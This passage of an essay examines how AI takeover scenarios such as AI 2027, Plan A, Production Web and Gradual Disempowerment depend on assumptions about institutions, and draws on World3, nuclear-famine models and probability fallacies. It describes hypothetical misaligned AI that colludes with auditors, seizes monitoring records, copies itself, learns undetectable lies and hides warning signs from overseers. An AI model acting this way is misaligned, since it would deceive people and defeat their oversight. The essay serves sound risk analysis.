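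Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the rules of the exercise have America make only good choices while everyone else follows their incentives, which includes trying to thwart America when that would benefit them.

The second rule was useful because it required the paper to explain why China would sign. The main reason given is that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The paper also had to assume that China would cheat as much as it could. It estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%. Either estimate could be badly wrong, but a critic who argues that China would cheat now has to estimate how many chips it could hide.

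The first rule is harder to defend, because the American government may be the actor that most needs the scrutiny. A president who wanted this deal would face opposition from AI companies, and then an election. The AI Futures Project openly says that the adoption of Plan A is a recommendation and that only the effects are predictions. This seems fair for the decision to sign, since every policy proposal assumes that somebody adopts it. But Plan A also needs good decisions for the next ten years. Alexander says the authors' "excuse" for expecting them is that AI forecasting tools will give voters and politicians trustworthy advice. That is a prediction about American voters, and it has more to do with whether they would take the advice than with how good the advice was.

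Readers had trouble with the mixture of hope and forecast. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects many of their comments. Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise the drafts, complained that it was hard to tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism, although a supplement is meant to separate them. Kyle Corbitt found the technology more or less plausible but the politics naive, because he couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The reader who wrote *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* liked the plan but thought it too long for all but the most committed.

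These complaints are about institutions that the authors described. A two-page paper calling for "international coordination" would not have mentioned the Canadians Corbitt objected to.

### Kokotajlo's challenge to Buterin

Buterin argued that defensive technology could stop the final attack in AI 2027. Kokotajlo asked him to show how in a story of three to five pages. The first page would cover defences and other preparations that people could start today and that would quietly build up during the early part of AI 2027. The second would describe the branching point, where events begin to differ noticeably from the original. The rest would run to about 2035 and show how the misaligned systems of OpenBrain and DeepCent fail to take over the world, even though they have persuaded business and political leaders to trust them. Buterin could instead choose an earlier branching point and explain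 why the leaders never trusted the systems.

Kokotajlo predicted that the story would be very hard to write, though he said he hoped he was wrong. His example was one of Buterin's own defences, loyal AI assistants. Somebody in the story would have to build them and get them to the public, but perhaps nobody would have the technical ability until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and its AI systems might already be working to undermine whoever tried.

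This is a good challenge because answering it requires a date. Buterin had said which defences would work, and Kokotajlo wanted to know who would have them by the time they were needed.

### Does a missing rescue story show that rescue is unlikely?

If Buterin or anyone else tried to write the story and failed, Kokotajlo could take the failure as evidence that the rescue wouldn't happen. The strength of that evidence depends on how often writers succeed when a rescue is likely.

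Take some invented numbers. You start out thinking that a rescue is as likely to be realistic as not. If it is realistic, a capable writer has a 30% chance of producing a convincing story about it, and if it isn't, she has a 10% chance of producing one anyway. A failure then has a probability of 70% in the first case and 90% in the second. After seeing one, you should lower your estimate from 50% to

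$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.44$$

That hardly matters. But if good writers succeeded 90% of the time when a rescue was realistic, the same failure would lower your estimate to 10%.

The first set of numbers is probably closer to the truth. The AI Futures Project ran a scenario contest and got about 15 entries, most of them weak. In one, life went on normally until a superintelligence broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. So people seem to find it hard to write a convincing story with either kind of ending. Few optimists have the time to write one. Kokotajlo told Sun at one point that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and at another that it took them a whole year.

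Kokotajlo doesn't ask his rivals for that much. They can borrow everything in AI 2027 up to the point where they disagree, and he has run sessions in which people wrote a whole scenario in three hours. He especially wants to hear from employees of AI companies who think that everything will be fine. They know the technology and have a strong motive to make their case, so if they kept trying and failing to fill three pages, that would be more worrying than 15 weak contest entries. We would learn little if they never tried. Kokotajlo's explanations for their silence are that they're busy and that nobody can hold them to a forecast they didn't write down.

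The test also depends on where the story starts. If leaders already trust a deceptive superintelligence when it opens, a failure to rescue them later is evidence only about that situation. Most of the chance of rescue might lie in the years before it. Kokotajlo was right to let Buterin choose the branching point, because otherwise he would have been testing a much narrower claim than the one they disagreed about.

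Some good outcomes also make poor stories. A writer in 1950 who had to explain year by year how the world would reach 2026 without another nuclear attack would have needed frightened officials to make the right decision again and again, and an editor might have rejected the story as implausible. MacAskill's many small measures against AI takeover would be hard to dramatize too, because none of them would make a dramatic turning point and the story would be about things that didn't happen.

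A good rescue story also doesn't show that rescue is likely. *AI 2040* tells one in great detail, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a long interview with him. Kokotajlo sees a chance of about 15% that the plan would still end in total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a probability of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to the draft was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and that the plan was the best available, which could be true even if it is unlikely to work.

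### One sudden takeover and one slow one

How much a writer has to say about institutions depends on how the takeover is supposed to work. In a sudden takeover, a single AI system becomes enormously more capable in a very short time, and nobody can stop it afterwards. The writer has to explain why a company built the system, and whether the company released it or it escaped. After that, regulators and rival firms have no time to act. The scenario depends almost entirely on two technical claims: that capabilities can jump that quickly, and that a system that starts with next to nothing can defeat everybody else.

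In a slow takeover, AI systems spread through the economy for years and cause accidents that people notice. A writer whose scenario has no sudden jump therefore has to show people responding badly to those accidents, and explain why so many of them went on using a technology that kept hurting them.

"Production Web", a story that the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021, is a good example. Companies start using software to help managers run their staff, and the software turns out to do it better than the managers. Firms that automate more of their management do better, and eventually some of them need no people at all. These firms trade with one another, each filling its own place in the market, and form a network of production that no longer has to please any human customer. By the time people can see that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic goods, and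 the companies can defend themselves. The network uses up the things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

This story requires shareholders to keep preferring the profits, and governments to keep leaving the companies alone, for years. No single machine has to be exceptionally intelligent, and none plots against humanity. If a large country banned firms without human managers, Critch would need to explain why the ban failed. He could say that automated firms abroad would drive the country's own out of business, or that the companies had captured its regulators. A reader needs these claims about trade policy and lobbying in the text because they explain why nobody prevents the catastrophe, as the sudden jump did in the other kind of scenario.

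A writer can also make the institutions better and the technical problem worse. In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people fix each problem as it appears. When a factory run by AI colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist, for example, people improve the auditing. But they never stop automating, and in the end the AI systems seize control of the sensors and records that people use to check on them. Christiano says this society handles AI more competently than he expects and faces a somewhat harder alignment problem than he expects.

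His story also shows that in a slow scenario, the repairs have to work well enough to make everyone confident, and then stop working. There would be no disaster if they always worked, but if they never did, a string of alarming failures might frighten people into stopping. This is partly a claim about engineering and partly a claim about what a government would conclude from ten accidents that its experts had fixed.

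It is hard to say whether people would carry on for so long. Governments became very cautious with nuclear weapons, but the world went on burning fossil fuels for decades after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. A slow takeover looks more like the fossil fuel case if the profits come early and the damage comes late and falls mostly on people who didn't profit.

### When the institutions are the mechanism

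In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues go further than Critch. They argue that the economy, culture and the state may each stop serving people once AI ends their dependence on people, even if no AI system fights for control and every one does what its owner asks.

The argument begins with the economy. Employers have to pay workers because they need their labor, and companies make what workers want to buy because workers spend their wages. Once AI systems can do most jobs better and more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, and more of what the economy produces goes to companies and machines instead of households. People who own shares may stay rich for a while, but they will be under pressure to let AI systems make their investment decisions, since those who don't will earn less. Eventually, ordinary people might be unable to afford land or energy because automated businesses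 can outbid them.

Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously, because until recently a song or a political idea could spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. That put some limit on how harmful it could be to them. AI systems now write, recommend and keep people company. As they produce more culture and pass more of it on to each other, ideas can spread without being good for anyone. One such idea might be that people should hand over more decisions to AI.

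The state also depends on taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who will obey orders. A government that loses all three falls, so even harsh rulers have had to make some concessions. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems did the policing and the paperwork, a general strike would no longer threaten the government. The country might still hold elections, but voters would be choosing between politicians who relied on AI systems for advice and passed laws too complicated for any human to follow.

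A summary of this scenario that left out the institutions would have nothing in it, because details such as who pays the taxes are part of how the catastrophe happens.

The natural objection is that people made these institutions and can remake them. A parliament could tax AI companies and share out the money, reserve certain offices for human beings, or keep AI systems out of election campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we normally use one institution to repair another. The state restrains companies, for example, while voters and the press restrain the state. If people are losing control of all of these at once, they may have no dependable institution left with which to repair the others. Companies can use their wealth to influence both the law and public opinion about it, and a country that holds back its AI economy risks falling behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues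 suggest measuring how much influence people still have in each area, limiting the role of AI in some areas, and giving people better tools for governing themselves. They don't claim to have a convincing plan for stopping the process.

Their reply depends a good deal on the word "together". If wages collapsed in 2035 but the government still needed human soldiers and officials until 2045, voters would have ten years to act, with an obvious grievance and most of their old power. The order of these losses may well differ between countries. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of a state that gets a great deal of money from oil rather than from their work. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it. A writer who wants to show that repair would fail has to say which institution fails first and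 how long the others last. Competition between countries may shorten those ten years but still leave voters some time to act.

*AI 2040* contains an unusually detailed attempt at such a repair. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in the story have jobs. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, which by Alexander's account starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that open research and competition between many similar AI products would keep the companies from manipulating elections. That deals with part of the worry, but Kulveit and colleagues would still ask why a government that no longer needs its citizens' work would keep paying them. *AI 2040* can answer that America makes only good choices, but its own rules don't allow that answer for anyone else.

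## Whether a different social response changes the ending

A dispute about what a government would do, such as whether it would keep paying a citizens' dividend, matters to the verdict on a scenario only if a different answer would change the ending. One way to check is to rerun the scenario with the same danger but a different response. Nobody can do this with a real takeover, but researchers have done it with computer models of economic collapse and of famine after a nuclear war.

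### Adding progress to the world models

In 1970, Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, built a computer model of the world for a visit by the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about economic growth. The model treats the world as a single region. It follows quantities such as population, capital, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100, and each affects the others. More capital, for example, means more pollution. Forrester's student Dennis Meadows and his team developed a refined version, World3, for the best-seller *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which predicted that civilization would collapse within a century if growth continued unchecked.

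Some large changes in behaviour don't prevent the collapse. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching unit, lets students rerun Forrester's model, and one exercise halves the normal birth rate from 4% a year to 2%. Population is then much lower and quality of life rises sharply. But the smaller population has about as much capital as before, pollution also rises sharply, and everything eventually crashes. *Model 8* suggests that people in Forrester's model may be spending the difference on larger houses and foreign holidays.

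Technical progress can make more difference. The Cultural Evolution Society points out that Forrester's model left it out. Robert Boyd added continuing progress to the model in a short paper in *Science* in 1972 and got a different ending. The next year, a research group at the University of Sussex published a detailed critique, *Models of Doom*, and the economist William Nordhaus published another. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, report that both the Sussex group and Nordhaus tried different rates of technological change and found that small changes made the models behave differently, and could even remove the collapse.

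A small change can have this effect because it compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that industrial output grows by 2% a year and that each unit of output always causes the same pollution. After a century, pollution is about seven times higher. If engineers also cut the pollution from each unit by 2% a year, it hardly changes:

$$1.02^{100} \approx 7.2 \qquad (1.02 \times 0.98)^{100} \approx 0.96$$

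A modeller who leaves out the second 2% has therefore done a lot to decide the ending.

The critics thought Forrester and Meadows had left out people's ability to adapt. World3 had no prices or markets, and no way to replace one resource with another. If copper ran short, nobody in the model would pay more for it or switch to aluminium. Marie Jahoda, a member of the Sussex group, said the model needed "an extra variable – man". Nordhaus complained Forrester had treated humanity as "a population of insentient beings".

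In their "Response to Sussex", Meadows and his co-authors said that they had built technological change into every relationship in the model. They had sorted technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not yet in use, and those not yet feasible. They left out the last group because they didn't want to stake the future on inventions that nobody had made and whose side effects nobody could assess. They also regarded technological optimism as the most dangerous reaction to their findings, because it distracted people from the problem of growth in a finite world.

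This is a good reply if the verdict is about policy, since a government would be unwise to rely on machines that don't exist. It is much weaker if the verdict is a forecast, because engineers were likely to invent something useful in the next hundred years, and leaving out every future invention makes collapse look more probable than it is.

The critics also made a large assumption. *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025) describes the Sussex group's view that enough social and technical progress could overcome natural limits, or at least keep delaying them. Progress would have to continue for as long as growth did, and extend to pollution control and food production as well as computers. Neither side had much data to settle the question. The reruns show that the prediction of collapse depended heavily on an assumption about society, but they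 don't show which assumption was right.

Later modellers got other endings. The Bariloche Foundation in Argentina published a model in 1976 that asked how poor countries could meet basic needs such as food and housing. When the model included technological change, production grew faster than population and living standards rose. Those countries had much less chance of meeting basic needs without it. *Understanding World Models*, a paper on how to compare such models, describes results ranging from mass starvation in the twenty-first century to prosperity for two or three times the population at the time. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, published in American Scientist, reports that studying the 150 equations behind *The Limits to Growth* gave no more confidence in its predictions.

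### Feeding people after a nuclear war

The famine studies are easier to interpret because the later researchers kept the physical damage almost the same. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

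These figures depend on assumptions about what the survivors do. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains that Xia's team assumed international food trade would stop, because countries would keep food for their own people. The team then tried several assumptions about livestock and waste.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumed social response. In one India–Pakistan war scenario, which puts 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, about 2.5 billion people have no food by the end of the second year if trade stops and farmers still give animals half their usual grain. If people instead eat all the grain meant for animals, waste nothing at home and share food equally around the world, there is enough for everyone.

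Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, did this more thoroughly for the Russian–American war scenario, in which 4,400 warheads explode over cities and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They took the crop losses from Xia's team and changed only the response. Their program works out the best use of the available food, month by month for ten years, and calculates what share of people could have 2,100 calories a day if everyone else got nothing.

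With no food trade and no adaptation, the result is 15%. The table gives the results for stronger responses, each of which includes the one above it.

| Response | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| People waste less and eat some of the crops meant for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Governments also ration food and put people before animals and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Countries also produce new foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

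The new foods include seaweed, greenhouse crops, potatoes and other cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein that bacteria make from natural gas. With the same amount of soot, there could be enough food for little more than a billion people or for everyone alive, depending on how society responds.

The table also shows that the effect of one response can depend on another. New foods add 17 percentage points without trade but 40 with it. One reason is that a country with a long coastline could soon grow more seaweed than its people could eat, and inland countries can get the surplus only through trade. Testing new foods only in a world without trade would therefore understate their potential effect by more than half.

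Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. They left out hoarding, riots, continued fighting, the collapse of banks and deaths from the explosions. Growing enough seaweed would take about 300 times as much synthetic rope as the world made in 2016, and somebody would have to spend $30 million to $300 million on research and trial plants before the war.

Trade is the most doubtful assumption, and Rivers and colleagues think most of it would stop unless countries had made agreements beforehand. Governments banned food exports in response to much smaller shocks in 2007 and 2008, during the Covid-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine. Bans by a few large exporters might be enough to start a cascade. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade system as a network and found that it withstands small shocks but not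 large ones. They say many countries would lose between half and all of their food imports in a nuclear winter.

History also provides some evidence that people would adapt. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched to staple crops, and Britain rationed food so effectively that the poorest people ate better than before the war, though increased meat imports may also have helped. Some adaptation in a nuclear winter wouldn't need a plan, because few people would keep turning maize into fuel once food prices had soared.

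The column without trade is probably the better guide, and some adaptation seems very likely. That still leaves a range from 29% to 68%, a difference of about 3 billion people. The amount of soot is also uncertain, and ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions another team, Reisner and colleagues, who expect less of it and a milder outcome. A better forecast of the war's death toll would therefore need research on both burning cities and export bans.

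### One stage of Carlsmith's estimate

For an AI takeover, the nearest equivalent is an estimate divided into stages, because a reader can change the number for society's response and leave the rest alone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in this way. Its numbers are several years old, but their structure is useful here. Each is the probability of one stage, given that the earlier stages have happened.

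1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do a great deal of harm, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
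5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six stages gives about 5%. In the fifth stage, which has probability *q*, society fails to correct the problem.

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times q \times 0.95 \approx 0.128\,q$$

The total falls to about 1.3% if *q* is 0.1 and rises to about 11.6% if *q* is 0.9. Two people who agree on every technical question can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of about nine if one has more faith in governments and companies.

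A good enough response could bring the total close to zero, but certain failure would raise it only to about 13%. Soares put the probability of ruin above 90%. Being more pessimistic about society's response at the fifth stage isn't enough to reach that figure from Carlsmith's, because all the other stages have to be nearly certain too. Someone who accepted all the other stages as certain but set *q* at 0.1 would reach only 10%, so the convergence claim needs a high *q* as well as confidence about the technology.

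In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change doesn't break the new figure down by stage. If only the fifth stage changed, *q* would have to rise from 0.4 to about 0.78 for the overall estimate to reach 10%, but smaller increases at several stages would have the same effect.

The value of *q* depends on how hard the failure is to correct. Carlsmith describes an easy case, in which a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In a hard case, the system has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers around the world. He thinks people might well correct such failures, but he doesn't regard this as guaranteed.

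The ending depends a lot on what people learn from *warning shots*, cases in which a fairly weak system misbehaves and somebody catches it. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress was gradual, people would see the problem well before it became catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in alarming ways. Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and they may solve the wrong one. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies they won't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch. Warning shots could then become rarer even though the systems were no safer, and people might conclude that they had fixed the problem.

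These seem like good reasons to think that seeing the danger isn't enough, but they leave *q* very uncertain because they don't show how a particular government would react to a particular warning. A company can recall a product within days, as Carlsmith notes, and a recall doesn't require anyone to understand why the product failed.

Changing only one number probably understates how much society matters, because people's decisions also affect the earlier stages. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or help a candidate win a Senate race, so somebody would be tempted to use them even if it was risky. He also points out that competition hasn't ruined safety in every industry. Drug companies compete, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits may have kept their standards up.

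Suppose the fourth and fifth stages have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 in a careful society, and 0.9 each in a careless one. The total is then about 0.6% for the careful society and 16% for the careless one, a factor of 27 instead of nine. These numbers are invented, and a society that lowers the fourth probability might not also lower the fifth. A system that does a trillion dollars of damage in a careful society has already got past careful people, so it may be unusually hard to stop.

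### When the danger can adapt too

The results for famine can't be applied to an AI takeover, mainly because a power-seeking AI system would try to resist containment, possibly with more intelligence than the people trying to contain it. Soot doesn't resist people's efforts to grow potatoes. Carlsmith makes the same point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to avoid being cleaned up.

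Suppose a disaster can happen in three ways, with chances of success of 60%, 50% and 10%. If it happens by accident, and chance picks one of the three ways with equal odds, the overall risk is 40%. Blocking the first way completely halves that risk to 20%. An opponent who knows the odds will choose the first way, so the risk starts at 60%. If people block that way, the opponent will use the second, and the risk falls only to 50%, a reduction of one sixth.

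Blocking the first two routes would cut the opponent's chance to 10%. Defence can therefore work, but a scenario in which it does has to cover the routes that remain after the first defence succeeds. The opponent also has to know which defences exist, and people could keep some secret.

An opponent can also interfere with the response. In a nuclear winter, everyone can see that the sky has gone dark, and a minister who bans food exports does so without an opponent steering her decision. A deceptive AI system might hide the first signs of trouble or advise the minister on what to do. It could then prevent several responses at once, which is a kind of shared-cause failure. The famine studies include no such interference, so they may make responses look more reliable than they would be in a takeover.

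People can recover from some attacks they fail to prevent. If a few thousand survivors could revive the species, as Vermeer of RAND thinks, an extinction scenario has to explain both the first attack and how the AI system keeps overcoming whatever the survivors try afterward.

An opponent, unlike soot, can also decide not to attack. Stockpiling food saves lives during a nuclear winter but does nothing to prevent one. Good monitoring and a government that can cut the power to a data centre, however, might lower an AI system's chance of success enough to make cooperation its better option. A scenario that begins with the attack leaves this effect out, because the system has already decided that its chances are good enough.

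## Whether added detail helps or distorts judgement

A scenario that covers the defenders' preparations, the attacker's other routes and the chance of a bargain will be long, and a long story has more ways to be wrong than a short one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the principle behind this the *conjunction rule*. For any two events *A* and *B*,

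$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

In the payments story, "the system resists a shutdown and the country loses control" can't be more probable than "the country loses control", because every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. This is true whether or not the two events are related. Few people would dispute this rule if they saw it written down, but a good story can still lead them to judge the longer description more probable.

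### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14% for the suspension alone. It was more than three times as high, at 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together, even though the second scenario includes the first.

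They did much the same with oil. They gave a 30% fall in American consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall combined with a dramatic price rise 0.36%.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. We also can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth. The story about Poland may have led the second group to overrate the danger. Or the first group may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland, in which case the detail improved people's judgement by reminding them how a break could happen. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded than to judge the chance of both, and that the easier judgement raises their estimate of the other.

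Some of their other experiments are less ambiguous because the same people saw both statements. In one, 115 students read about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. When the second statement was changed to say that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and a different man, Mr. G., was over 55, the share making the mistake fell to 29%. The connection between age and heart attacks seems to have misled people, and scenarios contain many such connections.

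Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible conclusions by likelihood. They ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, even though this motive rules out revenge and self-defence. A scenario writer who says the government did nothing because it feared China may likewise make the inaction more believable while ruling out every other reason for it.

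### How much a detail costs

Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* recommends that readers feel each added detail as a burden and ask how the writer knows it. In one of his examples, a nanotechnology war starts when China refuses to keep to an arms control agreement, and the reader should ask how the writer knows it will be China. He also warns that evidence for one claim in a package doesn't support the whole package. Someone with good evidence that AI will soon write software better than people do needs separate evidence about what the army will do.

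Yudkowsky measures the burden of added detail in *bits*, where each bit halves the probability. In an experiment he cites, 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unwed mothers. If the cuts have a 1 in 2 chance (one bit) and the support has a 1 in 16 chance (four bits), the two together have a 1 in 32 chance (five bits). People seem to average the two claims instead of adding their bits, so the believable claim makes up for the other.

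Adding the bits like this assumes that the cuts are equally likely whether or not the support happens. When two claims are connected, the second has to be judged on the assumption that the first is true, so a detail that nearly follows from the rest of the story barely lowers its probability. If a scenario already says that an AI system runs every power station in a country, adding that the energy minister is worried about it makes the scenario only slightly less probable, while adding that she resigns on a Tuesday in March makes it much less probable. For the Polish question, Yudkowsky suggests dividing the estimate by at least four, which is roughly enough to correct the forecasters' mistake but would be far too much for the detail about the worried minister.

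Specifying a Tuesday also makes no difference to whether the country loses control. It makes that exact story less likely, but the same outcome could happen on any other day. A commenter on the essay defends detailed scenarios on these grounds, saying they usually mean that something *like* this will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would ignore a general warning. The commenter admits that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

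### Disagreeing with the story and accepting the ending

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay, goes through the scenario month by month and rejects much of it. Its author doesn't expect a single American company to be three months ahead of its rivals. He thinks China could be level or even ahead by August 2027, doubts that AI will be among the president's top priorities, and thinks a blockade of Taiwan is quite likely. He expects the public to be more confused than in the scenario, and the companies to be worse at keeping secrets. Yet he predicts almost the same ending, with humans losing control mostly in 2028 instead of late 2027.

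His disagreements are nearly all about governments, companies and the public, and none of them would lead to anyone surviving. This shows how a person can think a story improbable and its ending probable. His agreement about the ending isn't independent evidence for it, because he shares the premise that AI 2027 most depends on, that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves.

He also explains why a story can be more likely than any other single story and still be misleading about dates. The team wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what the most plausible next step was, which leaves out wars, tariffs, scandals and everything else that is unlikely on any given day but likely to happen sooner or later. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of taking six months longer. The most likely single course of events is that every step finishes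 on time, but the chance of that is only

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3%. Three delays, adding up to a year and a half, would be much more typical. The essay puts the most likely single story at the end of 2027 and the midpoint of the forecast around 2030 or 2031. Adding one particular war to the scenario wouldn't fix this, since that war probably won't happen either. A reader who wants a date has to think about delays in general, and a more detailed story is little help with that.

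### Eight chances of 5%

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 persuades readers through narrative techniques when it should persuade them through forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify these techniques. The language starts out neutral and later becomes emotional, and the graphs and citations make a thriller look scientific. Five AI systems appear one after another, each more impressive than the last, and Marcus complains that the text never really explains how anybody builds them.

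One of these techniques is especially relevant here because it uses institutions. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story moves to Washington, where the president has seen an early version in a briefing and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably close. A presidential briefing about such a system is easy to believe, so the scene may make the system itself seem more real. If Marcus is right, the social detail hides the lack of a technical argument. But a vague passage doesn't show that the technology is impossible. Marcus calls the scenario's appendix on superhuman programming thoughtful, though he thinks it shows only that such programming could arrive in 2027.

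He then tries to put a number on the whole story. He supposes that it needs eight separate things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity:

$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

That is about one in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of tame human-like creatures replacing us within the next decade is indistinguishable from zero, and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

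A calculation like this can go badly wrong even if every one of the eight numbers is right. Yudkowsky's name for the error is the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress turns out to be very fast. If it does, each of the eight things has an independent 50% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, none of them can happen. Each then has an overall chance of 5%, exactly as Marcus assumes. But the chance of all eight is

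$$0.1 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.0004$$

or 0.04%, which is ten million times his figure. The eight events depend on one shared cause, so learning that the first few have happened should make us expect the others.

People also tend to avoid giving very high probabilities. If they give each of ten stages a 90% chance when the right figure is 99%, they will get 35% for all ten instead of 90%. Some stages may also be unnecessary for the ending. If the ending in the last example required only three of the eight events, its chance would be about 1.3%, before counting any routes to it that the scenario leaves out. Marcus's figure is for the story "as advertised", with everything on time, but he uses it to dismiss the ending too. Elsewhere in the article he is more careful, writing that a late breakthrough would delay the timeline and that he can't promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten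 years.

Carlsmith's six stages avoid the first of these errors because each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, though the other two could still make his total too low. The fallacy can also exaggerate the danger. Soares acknowledged that his long list of things that have to go right for humanity to survive will make survival look hopeless if the reader treats them as independent.

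Dividing scenarios into stages is still useful, because someone who judges the ending in one go can easily miss a step that almost certainly fails. Marcus was right to look for such steps, but it is hard to decide which of them the ending needs.

### What a list does to the rest

A writer can also make an outcome seem more likely just by describing it more fully. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but people generally judge the longer description more probable. The list may remind them of accidents they had forgotten, or make the ones they knew about more prominent. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

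Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young actress with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the longer list, the three added conditions and "none of the above" got a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

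In another test, 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of these could happen, but the four average estimates added up to 164%. When the researchers gave medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or not, the estimates added up to 99%. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports that estimates for two possibilities added up to more than 100% in some experiments and less in others.

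The way a case is described can also change what people do about it. Redelmeier and his co-authors gave medical students the same facts about a patient with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

A book that describes an AI takeover in 50 pages and covers every other outcome with "or perhaps we will be lucky" is like the short list given to the Stanford doctors. Its readers may overestimate the chance of a takeover because it doesn't describe the alternatives. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which is a good reason to want the rival scenario that Kokotajlo asked Buterin for.

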